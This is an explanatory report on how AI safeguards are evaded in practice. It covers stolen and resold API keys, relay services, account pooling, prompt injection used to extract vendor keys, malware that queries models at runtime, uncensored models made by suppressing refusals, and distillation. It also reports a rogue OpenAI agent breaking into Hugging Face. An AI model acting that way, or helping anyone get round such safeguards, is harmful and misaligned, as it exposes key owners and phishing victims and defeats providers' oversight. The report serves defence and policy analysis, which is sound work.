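In the Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished, Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, said chatbots generally have three layers of protection. Filters check the request before it reaches the model, the model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and more filters check its answer before the user sees it. Willner called these defences "deeply imperfect" because they block legitimate requests and let harmful ones through.

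Companies use examples of misuse to improve the layers. After Reuters told Google about its results, Google said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but would not describe the changes. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports disabling offenders' accounts and projects and using their conversations to strengthen its filters and the model. Anthropic did much the same after finding GTG-30006, and shared its findings with government and industry partners.

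Stricter filters use more computing power and can also drive away the company's customers. Several people in the industry told Reuters that companies worry about users leaving for products that refuse less. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company with "the least restrictive policies" has an advantage in attracting users. When a filter blocks a login form, a developer or a phisher can often switch to another model in minutes.

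Providers can avoid some wrongful refusals by verifying who their customers are. A security firm that builds fake login pages for staff training could prove its identity and get help that the provider refuses to others. Knowing who the customer is would help the provider judge the purpose of a request when the request itself doesn't make it clear. But a verified employee could still misuse the access, and vetting everyone who wants an ordinary login form would be impractical.

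Anthropic also found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, model evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

A ban disrupts offenders more when they have built a whole system around one provider's model. But someone who needs only a few fake pages can open another free account. In its investigations of influence operations, Anthropic saw people switch between accounts and use foreign phone numbers. To keep such users out, a provider has to recognise the person or the pattern of work, since they may never use the old account details again.

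The offender may also go to another company. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that threat actors sometimes use several AI models at different points in an operation. The Chinese-language group that asked ChatGPT about automating its work with DeepSeek had evidently considered this. If one provider bans a user without telling the others, they may have to find the same person on their own. Stolen API keys also make enforcement harder, because the account belongs to an innocent customer.

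Banning an account also does not disable software that its user has already built. Anthropic closed the account of a likely consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on the customer's own computers with a local model, so the ban did not shut it down. A phishing page is much simpler, and once its owner has copied it to another server, it may keep working without the model that wrote it.

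## Misuse through stolen API keys and resold access

A phisher whose accounts keep getting banned can use someone else's, most simply with a stolen API key. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access to AI models, describes a key to the company's hosted OpenAI models as a string of 52 random letters and numbers. The key is practically impossible to guess, but the service will treat requests from anyone who copies it as the owner's.

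A program with an API key can send thousands of requests an hour, all billed to the key's owner, while a chatbot's user normally types each request by hand. Developers can also use an API key to build a language model into their own products, whose users may not know which model they are using.

Even for a single phishing page, a stolen key lets the phisher work under another customer's name, but it saves little money. In 2024, 1,000 tokens of output from Claude 2 cost $0.024 (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking*), so a page of 5,000 tokens would have cost 12 cents. Free access matters much more to someone who runs AI agents for weeks.

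### From exposed key to paying customer

Many keys leak because developers carelessly leave them in public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots, which criminals constantly search. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets. Thieves also take keys from companies they have already broken into.

*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook University put working keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic inside 300 decoy software packages. They published the packages without advertising them. A bot tested one of the Amazon keys within eight seconds. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, until someone spent the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think thieves had checked and resold the keys, and that the spending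 began when a buyer needed them.

Amazon saw a similar trade in the autumn of 2026, when its decoy servers attracted criminals' AI agents. According to Heaton, the agents in the largest campaign stole AI keys and ran on them while searching for more. They graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to, and rated keys low if they had been public for more than 30 days. In October, the security company Bitsight reported that stolen keys were being used to run an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums (Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

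Some criminals specialise in selling access to language models through stolen API keys. Google calls their services "LLM mixers" because they pool stolen keys and let customers use whichever ones still work. One of them, Jet Night, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that some organisations' losses reached $1 million before they cut off the access. Jet Night would need a month's payment from about 16,700 people to cover a bill of that size, which makes Google's belief that the service runs on stolen keys plausible.

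Anthropic lists three things that criminals gain from AI credentials: something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the provider's records link the activity to the key's owner. Whoever finds a key can sell it without using it, to a reseller who then charges subscriptions for access. The subscribers get the computing and the cover, so a phisher can use a stolen key without knowing how to steal one.

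Resellers often don't give customers the stolen keys. Instead, customers send requests to a relay, a server that adds a stolen key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. The provider can see the request and whose key it carries, but not who the buyer is. The relay may hold records of both the buyer and the request, which makes it valuable evidence if investigators can seize it.

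### The first reports and Storm-2139

In May 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for this kind of theft. They had watched attackers steal cloud credentials through a flaw in a website's software and then look for AI models the victim could use. The attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services. It also referred to an open-source relay program, which suggested the attackers planned to sell access.

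Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim $46,080 a day. The calculation assumed that the attacker used Claude 2 at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens a minute, in four of Amazon's regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

**500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080**

This figure is a worst-case estimate, not a measured loss. Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), raised it to more than $100,000 for a newer, more expensive model. Sysdig also recorded more than 85,000 actual requests, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11, 2024.

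About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig could read were for role-playing conversations, mostly sexual. One user was a student in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, who wanted help with a university project. These users evidently wanted a chatbot that was free or that they could not otherwise get. The sample leaves out the more careful attackers, who checked whether a victim's account was recording prompts and avoided it if it was.

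Microsoft discovered a larger operation in late July 2024, when it noticed that customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited images. It calls the group responsible Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users. The tools had a simple interface, so users did not need to write code. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

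Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize one of the group's websites. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but acknowledges in its complaint that it does not know exactly how the defendants got every key. The stolen keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

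The complaint describes a relay program with the same name as the one in Sysdig's first report. This is weak evidence that the cases are connected, since anyone could download the program. Neither case involved phishing code, but the relay would have worked just as well for someone who wanted a model to write a fake login page.

### Attacks that ran on stolen keys

By 2026, hackers were using stolen keys to run whole attacks. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. GTG-50014 stole victims' AI API keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks.

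With this key they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. The French-speaking hacker who had searched the Android apps also used the key to work on a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police, which Anthropic believes was branding rather than phishing.

The affiliates did use phishing elsewhere, sending deceptive messages, making phone calls and imitating companies' web addresses to trick employees into giving them access. Anthropic does not say whether Claude wrote any of the pages, or whether the affiliates used the stolen key for that work. The case therefore shows that the same criminals phished and used stolen AI access, but not that they used the stolen access for phishing.

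GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. A custom program found keys in public software packages, checked that they worked and switched between them. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners.

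The hacker also stole passwords by adding code to hacked websites to copy what people typed when they signed in. Part of a phishing kit does much the same job, but these visitors were on the real websites, so this was not phishing.

### A reseller that cheated its customers

Buyers of stolen access may not get the model they paid for. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

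Anthropic found another operation that offered discounts on several leading models. Its downloads imitated popular tools such as Claude Code but collected every password and login session on the victim's device. If a victim reset an account, the program could collect and send the new session too.

These cases are the closest to phishing in this trade, because the criminals posed as legitimate sellers to get into people's accounts. Anthropic does not say whether a model helped write the fake sites or the software.

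The first scheme also makes it harder to trace code to a model. If a phisher had bought "Claude" from GTG-50021 and used it to write a bank login page, the wrong model would appear in the payment records and in the phisher's confession. Anthropic would find no matching request in its records and would be right to say that Claude had not written the page. Any reseller can also keep its customers' requests and the answers, and may use them for distillation.

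### Pooled accounts and intermediaries

An offender can get some of the same cover without stealing anything. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that two groups linked to China were trying to get large-scale access to models. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script would give the group a steady supply of these accounts, so banning any one would hardly matter.

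The other, UNC5673, mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used intermediary software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling lets users share costs and lets their software use several companies' models through one connection.

Pooling accounts makes it harder for a provider to judge a customer by one account's history. If a phishing kit takes 60 requests to write, spreading them evenly over 20 accounts leaves only three in each, and some of those accounts may be with other providers.

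Many developers use this kind of software for ordinary reasons, such as tracking spending across several models. Google does not report that either group used its pooled accounts to write phishing code.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Intermediary software is also a good target for key thieves. LiteLLM, a popular open-source program, lets a company's products send requests to several AI providers through one gateway, so the company may keep the keys for all of those providers in one place.

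In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with LiteLLM and several other software projects, including the security scanner Trivy. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP got in through compromised software packages and malicious code changes submitted to the projects. It then added a program that stole credentials from the systems where developers build their software.

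The program stole secrets such as Amazon cloud keys and GitHub access tokens. TeamPCP made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion groups. Google said the attack on LiteLLM could also have exposed a large number of AI keys, given how many people use LiteLLM, but it did not give a count.

An attacker with access to a company's AI systems could run up charges. Google warns that the attacker could also use internal models and tools to find sensitive files or plan a way deeper into the network. The theft made this possible, but Google does not report that TeamPCP did it.

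Anthropic saw several other attackers steal keys from AI products built on LiteLLM. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. GTG-50020, a criminal group that also ran phishing sites, stole an AI vendor's keys in a similar way. Heaton reports that the agents Amazon watched tried LiteLLM's default administrator password.

### Malicious programs that call a model while running

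In the cases described so far, a person or an agent used the model to prepare or carry out an attack. Some malicious programs instead contact a model themselves after reaching the victim's computer.

HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, works in four steps:

1. It sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program.
2. Gemini returns the program's source code.
3. HONESTCUE turns the code into a working program in the computer's memory, without saving it to disk.
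4. The new program downloads another piece of malware and runs it.

Security software often looks for suspicious files, so code that exists only in memory is harder to find. Google thinks one person or a small group with limited skill was behind HONESTCUE and was still testing the idea.

The PROMPTFLUX malware, which Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in June 2025, used Gemini to disguise itself. One version prompted the model to rewrite the whole program every hour so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The malware was unfinished. Its author had switched off some features, and Google found that it could not yet break into a computer or network.

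The Russian state-backed group APT28 used a third program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in 2025. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it queried an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, probably using stolen API tokens, to get commands for collecting documents and information about the computer.

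HONESTCUE's requests were as ambiguous as a request for a login form. The program requested code that downloads a file and runs it, which many software updaters also do. Google thinks people would be unlikely to judge such a request malicious without knowing that it came from malware.

A program like this can also help identify its author. PROMPTFLUX had a Gemini API key written into its code. The provider can use such a key to find the account it belongs to, look for other requests made with it, and disable it, which cuts off model access for every copy of the malware that relies on that key. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTFLUX.

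Tracing a stolen API key leads to its owner, who is another victim. The provider's records may still show when and from where the malware called the model, and the provider can use them to warn the owner that the key was stolen. Malware authors can also plan for losing a key. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that used Gemini to operate the victim's phone, could receive a new key from its control server.

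The fixed requests are also useful evidence, because analysts who find an ordinary malicious file usually have to guess what someone asked a model to write. HONESTCUE contained its requests, so Google could read them even though the code Gemini returned was never saved to disk. However, PROMPTFLUX requested whichever version of one Gemini model was newest, so copies that ran months apart could have received code from different versions.

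### Which cases involve phishing

None of these cases documents a stolen key or a resold account producing a phishing page.

| Case | Connection to phishing |
|---|---|
| Sysdig's reports, 2024 | None reported; about 95% of readable prompts were role-play |
| Storm-2139 | None reported; mainly sexual images |
| GTG-50014 | Affiliates phished employees, but no known link to the stolen AI key |
| GTG-50029 | None reported; stole passwords on real websites it had hacked |
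| GTG-50021 | Posed as a seller to steal accounts; no evidence that AI wrote the code |
| UNC6201 and UNC5673 | None reported for the pooled accounts |
| LiteLLM compromise | None reported |
| HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX | None reported; both are malware |

Someone has very probably used stolen keys or resold access for phishing. The keys give access to the same models that wrote login pages in other cases, and criminal services need such access to operate. Xanthorox, for example, ran on commercial models. But a phisher who buys from a reseller has no account of their own with the provider, so investigators are least likely to find these cases.

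### What key owners and providers can do

The best protection is to keep keys out of places where others can find them. Microsoft tells customers to check code and training material for keys before publishing, replace keys regularly and monitor who has access to them. For products in regular use, it recommends a sign-in system that gives each person or program its own identity and permissions.

Once a key has been public, the owner needs to cancel it. Deleting it from the code is not enough, because copies remain in the project's history and with anyone who has already taken it. The owner may have very little time. Heaton reports that in one attack Microsoft studied, an AI agent went from searching for exposed secrets to taking data from the victim's cloud key store in five minutes.

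Owners can also make a stolen key less useful by giving each app its own key with few permissions, turning off AI services they don't use and setting a spending cap. In the Stony Brook experiment, every drained AI key had unrestricted permissions.

These limits protect well against a million-dollar bill but not against phishing. An attacker can generate a fake login page with a key restricted to text requests to one model, and the page costs only a few cents, too little to reach any sensible spending cap.

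Alarms for unusual activity have the same weakness. The 61,000 requests in three hours that Sysdig reported would stand out on most companies' accounts. But if a shop's chatbot makes 20,000 requests a day, a phisher who adds 30 increases its traffic by only 0.15%.

The owner may also be unable to find out what the thief asked for. Sysdig saw attackers turn off the logs that store prompts and answers. A separate Amazon log still recorded which model they had called but not what they had written, so an owner with only that log could not tell whether they had asked for a phishing page.

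Replacing the key does not always end the theft. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys in their victims' accounts to keep access after the old ones stopped working. In one of Google's cases, an attacker disguised a new account as an internal billing tool.

Providers can see more activity than any one customer can. If a key normally used to answer questions about hotel bookings is used to write fake bank pages, the provider can compare those requests with the owner's past use. This helps less when the owner is a web design company, because its usual requests also involve writing web pages. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers also look for network traffic from the services that pool accounts, though legitimate developers use some of the same software.

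Disabling a suspicious key may shut down the innocent owner's product, and it leaves the reseller's other keys working. Microsoft went further with Storm-2139. Masada explains in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access, added safeguards and used the courts to seize the group's website. Members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

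The wider trade in stolen API access continued. Jet Night has publicly admitted to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys. Customers can then wait for the service to find new keys.

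## Leaked, downloadable and copied models

A company can cancel a stolen API key, but it cannot recall a model that has leaked. People use "leak" for three different events: someone copies a model's weights without permission, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download, or a competitor uses the model's answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. A phisher who has the weights has the original model or an altered version of it, whereas a distilled model is a different model with some of the original's abilities.

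### Weights that escape

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too far to contain.

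Later leaks mattered less. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In July 2024, a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly appeared online a day before Meta published it.

None of the phishing cases described earlier involves leaked weights. Someone who runs a leaked model at home leaves few traces, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. But phishers have had little reason to look for leaked files. Bluekit's default model was a version of Llama, for example, and Meta has let anyone download newer Llama models since July 2023.

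Criminals would gain more from stealing one of today's best closed models, because they cannot download anything as good. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. That finding doesn't cover groups Google doesn't track or attacks it couldn't see. Google also points out that a thief may not need to break in, since an API customer can try to copy a model's abilities from its answers.

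### A criminal group's attempts to reach an unreleased model

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The group also phished with fake verification pages that relayed a real company's identity check, so victims completed the genuine check while the group captured their documents and login sessions. Anthropic does not say whether a model wrote the relay.

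The group then used prompt injection to extract one AI vendor's keys for several companies' models from the vendor's automated evaluation system. Within about four days, the group had tried similar attacks on roughly 30 AI companies.

The group tried to reach the unreleased Claude model but never did. Anthropic says the group did not get into the company's own systems either. Even if one attempt had worked, the group might only have been able to send requests to the model. Anthropic could have cut off that access once it noticed, which it could not do with stolen weights.

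*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a rogue OpenAI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face. However, the models that matter most for phishing are the site's public ones, which people can download without breaking in.

### More than 11,000 uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the language models on Hugging Face that lack proper content filters and safeguards. They could not test every model because the site had about 700,000 in June 2024, and installing them all on a single computer, at ten minutes or more each, would have taken more than 13 years.

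The researchers worked from the models' public descriptions, which are often incomplete, though many list the older models and datasets that the developer used. They mapped 17,104 models, with links showing which had come from which. They labelled 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored, along with 171 datasets, and trained a program to infer the remaining labels from the links.

For instance, one developer trained an uncensored model further on a dataset of harmful content, according to the new model's description. The description didn't mention safeguards, but the new model was very probably uncensored too.

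The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. With a sample of that size, up to about 4% of the 11,598, or roughly 500 models, could still be misclassified.

Developers had made these models in several ways:

- Some trained a model on harmful material, to make it better at producing more.
- Others trained one on ordinary conversations after deleting every refusal.
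- Others edited the weights directly to suppress refusals, which is cheaper than further training.
- Many models were merged or compressed versions of existing uncensored ones.

Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer never trained to refuse requests. Most of the people who downloaded it presumably wanted something to build on. The study shows that models that don't refuse requests are very easy to find, but the download counts are weak evidence of how many criminals use them.

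The researchers searched seven directories of AI tools to see who was using the models. They found 188 web applications whose underlying models they could identify, 52 of which used uncensored models. The applications offered sexual role-play and stories, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The team also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub, mostly for unrestricted chat.

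Phishing was not one of the four kinds of misuse that the study examined. Its malicious code category could include phishing pages, but does not separate them from other code such as ransomware. The closest connection to phishing is an earlier study, which Lin and colleagues cite, of criminal AI services that offered to make phishing websites and sometimes ran on uncensored models.

The researchers found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users gave beginners instructions and scripts for building a substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. This suggests some offenders would rather run a free model than pay for a service, though 32 listings is a small number.

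Removing the models would be difficult. Hugging Face acted only when users reported one. A third of the uncensored models had also spread to five other large hosting sites, and deleting a model from one site leaves the copies on others.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares them using the Cyber ECI, an index of models' cybersecurity skills from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

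The answer depends on the models and the tests:

| Estimate | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The general figure comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The July estimate comes from *How Far Behind are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The October figure does not prove that the gap has widened again since July, because Epoch used a different index and a newer model.

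Public tests may also overstate some models' abilities. Zhipu ranked GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested GLM-5.2 on its own software problems, which could not have been in the training data. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus models in Zhipu's comparison.

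A six-month lag hardly matters for a basic phishing page, which stays useful as long as people type passwords into forms. ChatGPT could already build such a page in 2023, so an open-weight model could be three years behind and still be good enough.

The best open-weight models need expensive computers, but a phisher can use a smaller model. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

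A six-month delay matters much more for attacks that only the newest models can carry out. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build complete, sophisticated exploits without help (exploits are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software). Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. The delay gave defenders time to fix some of the flaws.

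When developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, the fix can reveal the flaw. Open-weight models can now exploit such flaws before the update arrives. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied such fixes for the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A model released years later would have been useless for this, because users would already have updated.

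Defenders get no equivalent head start against phishing pages. A bank can't stop a fake login page by patching its own software, because the page deceives the customer and never touches that software.

### How distillation copies an ability

Some distillation is open and authorised. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, then published the weights. DeepSeek also allows others to distil R1. The dispute is about companies that copy a closed model secretly and against its owner's terms.

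By Anthropic's account, a secret campaign has roughly five steps:

1. The lab gets access to the model through proxy services, which run thousands of accounts opened with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen keys.
2. It sends requests that cover the skills it wants, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers and as much of the model's reasoning as it can get.
4. It discards the bad examples and cleans up the others, often with the help of another model.
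5. It trains its own model on the result.

In the last step, the student model learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a single answer of *n* tokens, training tries to reduce this loss:

**loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)**

Here p₁ is the probability that the student assigns to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 2.3. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3, and the student is likely to reproduce the teacher's answer.

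The calculation needs the teacher's text but not its weights. After training on millions of the teacher's answers, the student may also solve new problems in a similar way, though a small student can't learn everything a large teacher has learned.

### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had run distillation campaigns against Claude. It gave totals for five of the companies. The daily averages below assume that each company spread its requests evenly over the period.

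| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day.

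At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. It focused on software engineering and long tasks that a model carries out with tools. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

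Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to US senators, which AsiaOne covered in June in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's count was then nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, made through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total is five times higher. Alibaba may have greatly increased its requests in the summer, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed.

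These figures measure traffic. It is unclear how much capability each company gained, because the same number of requests could teach very different amounts depending on how a company used them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to hacking. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. Anthropic says they had first tried Fable, its most powerful generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. They then switched to models they thought had weaker safeguards.

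If this account is right, some of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from an American model. Its ability to write phishing pages may have come from elsewhere, since Zhipu's challenges were about finding and exploiting flaws. Alibaba's campaign is more relevant to phishing software, because building a control panel or automating phishing requires software engineering and tool use. But Qwen models could write web pages long before 2026, so the copied answers probably improved an existing skill.

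### Can hacking skill transfer through unrelated answers?

More broadly, Anthropic claims that distillation can give a student dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. It says the student picks up the teacher's general reasoning, which helps with almost every task, but not the teacher's safeguards. The claim comes from Anthropic's own research, but the September report includes no data or description of the experiments.

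The idea is plausible because much of hacking is ordinary programming and patiently testing one explanation after another. A student model that has learned to debug a shopping site from Claude's answers should be somewhat better at debugging malware, and even better at writing a fake shopping site.

However, the student model may have already acquired a lot of hacking knowledge in pretraining. Distillation could then have taught it to use that knowledge, and a similar amount of training on data from any good source might have worked as well. Even a small share of a large collection can also contain many examples, since 0.1% of 100 million exchanges would be 100,000.

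Zhipu's behaviour counts slightly against the strongest version of the claim, that answers about other subjects are enough. If they were, Zhipu would have had less reason to write hacking challenges and look for a model that would solve them. Unrelated answers may help a little, and hacking examples much more.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one student model on different material: Claude's answers with all security content removed, the same number of answers from a weaker teacher, and the student's own answers. They would give each copy the same hacking and phishing-code tasks and record refusals separately from failures. If the copy trained on Claude's answers did best, the improvement would have come from the teacher and not just from extra training.

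### The companies' replies and Anthropic's interest

Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry outside office hours, according to 林. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June accusation when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

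Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another of the companies that Anthropic later accused. Tian said that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the accusation, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

The US government has made similar accusations. In July 2026 it said Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology to build its main model, and China denied this (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). China's commerce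 ministry called the claims baseless and said the United States wanted to monopolise the industry.

The agencies' warning makes Anthropic's account more credible, but the warning may not be fully independent, because the companies that run the models hold most of the evidence.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying as well as a safety one. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, but objected that unauthorised copying lets competitors develop models faster and sell them for less. Anthropic therefore has good reason to look hard for copying, and its counts of accounts and requests may well be accurate. Its claims about what the copies can do, particularly the claim about hacking skill, deserve more caution because nobody else can check them yet.

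### When Kimi or DeepSeek replied with Claude

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. If so, some people who thought they were talking to Kimi, Moonshot's model, were talking to Claude.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fake accounts, mostly to Anthropic's Opus models. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary customer. DeepSeek chose some of the people who used its models through outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies also saved exchanges to train their models.

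In a similar case, Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi sent Claude's answers back to the customers, so the code they received came from Xiaomi's own model.

The forwarded requests came from an engineer at a large Chinese state company, an IT worker handling Russian defence data, and developers of a police surveillance system, among others. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware of it. None of Anthropic's examples involves phishing.

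Still, a phisher could easily have been among the people whose requests went to Claude. If one asked Kimi for a hotel login page during those ten days, Claude might have written it, even though the phisher's chat history would name Kimi. Anthropic would have a record of the request under a fake account in Singapore or Japan, but that record wouldn't show that the phisher had used Kimi. An investigator would need Moonshot's records to connect it to the phisher's chat history.

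Forwarding can also spoil experiments. If researchers use a company's online service to test how well its model writes phishing code, or how often it refuses, some of the answers may come from another company's model. They can avoid this by running the downloaded weights on their own computers, where no one can redirect the requests.

### The dispute over open release

People who defend open-weight models focus on how much the models add to the tools criminals already have. A phisher can rent a finished kit, copy an old one, or ask a chatbot for a login form without revealing its purpose. Defenders therefore argue that losing a new open-weight model would make little difference to most phishers.

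Open weights also have benefits. Companies can adapt a model to their work and keep private data on their own computers, and independent researchers can study the model. Defenders use such models too. GLM-5.2 helped contain the rogue OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, according to Udinmwen.

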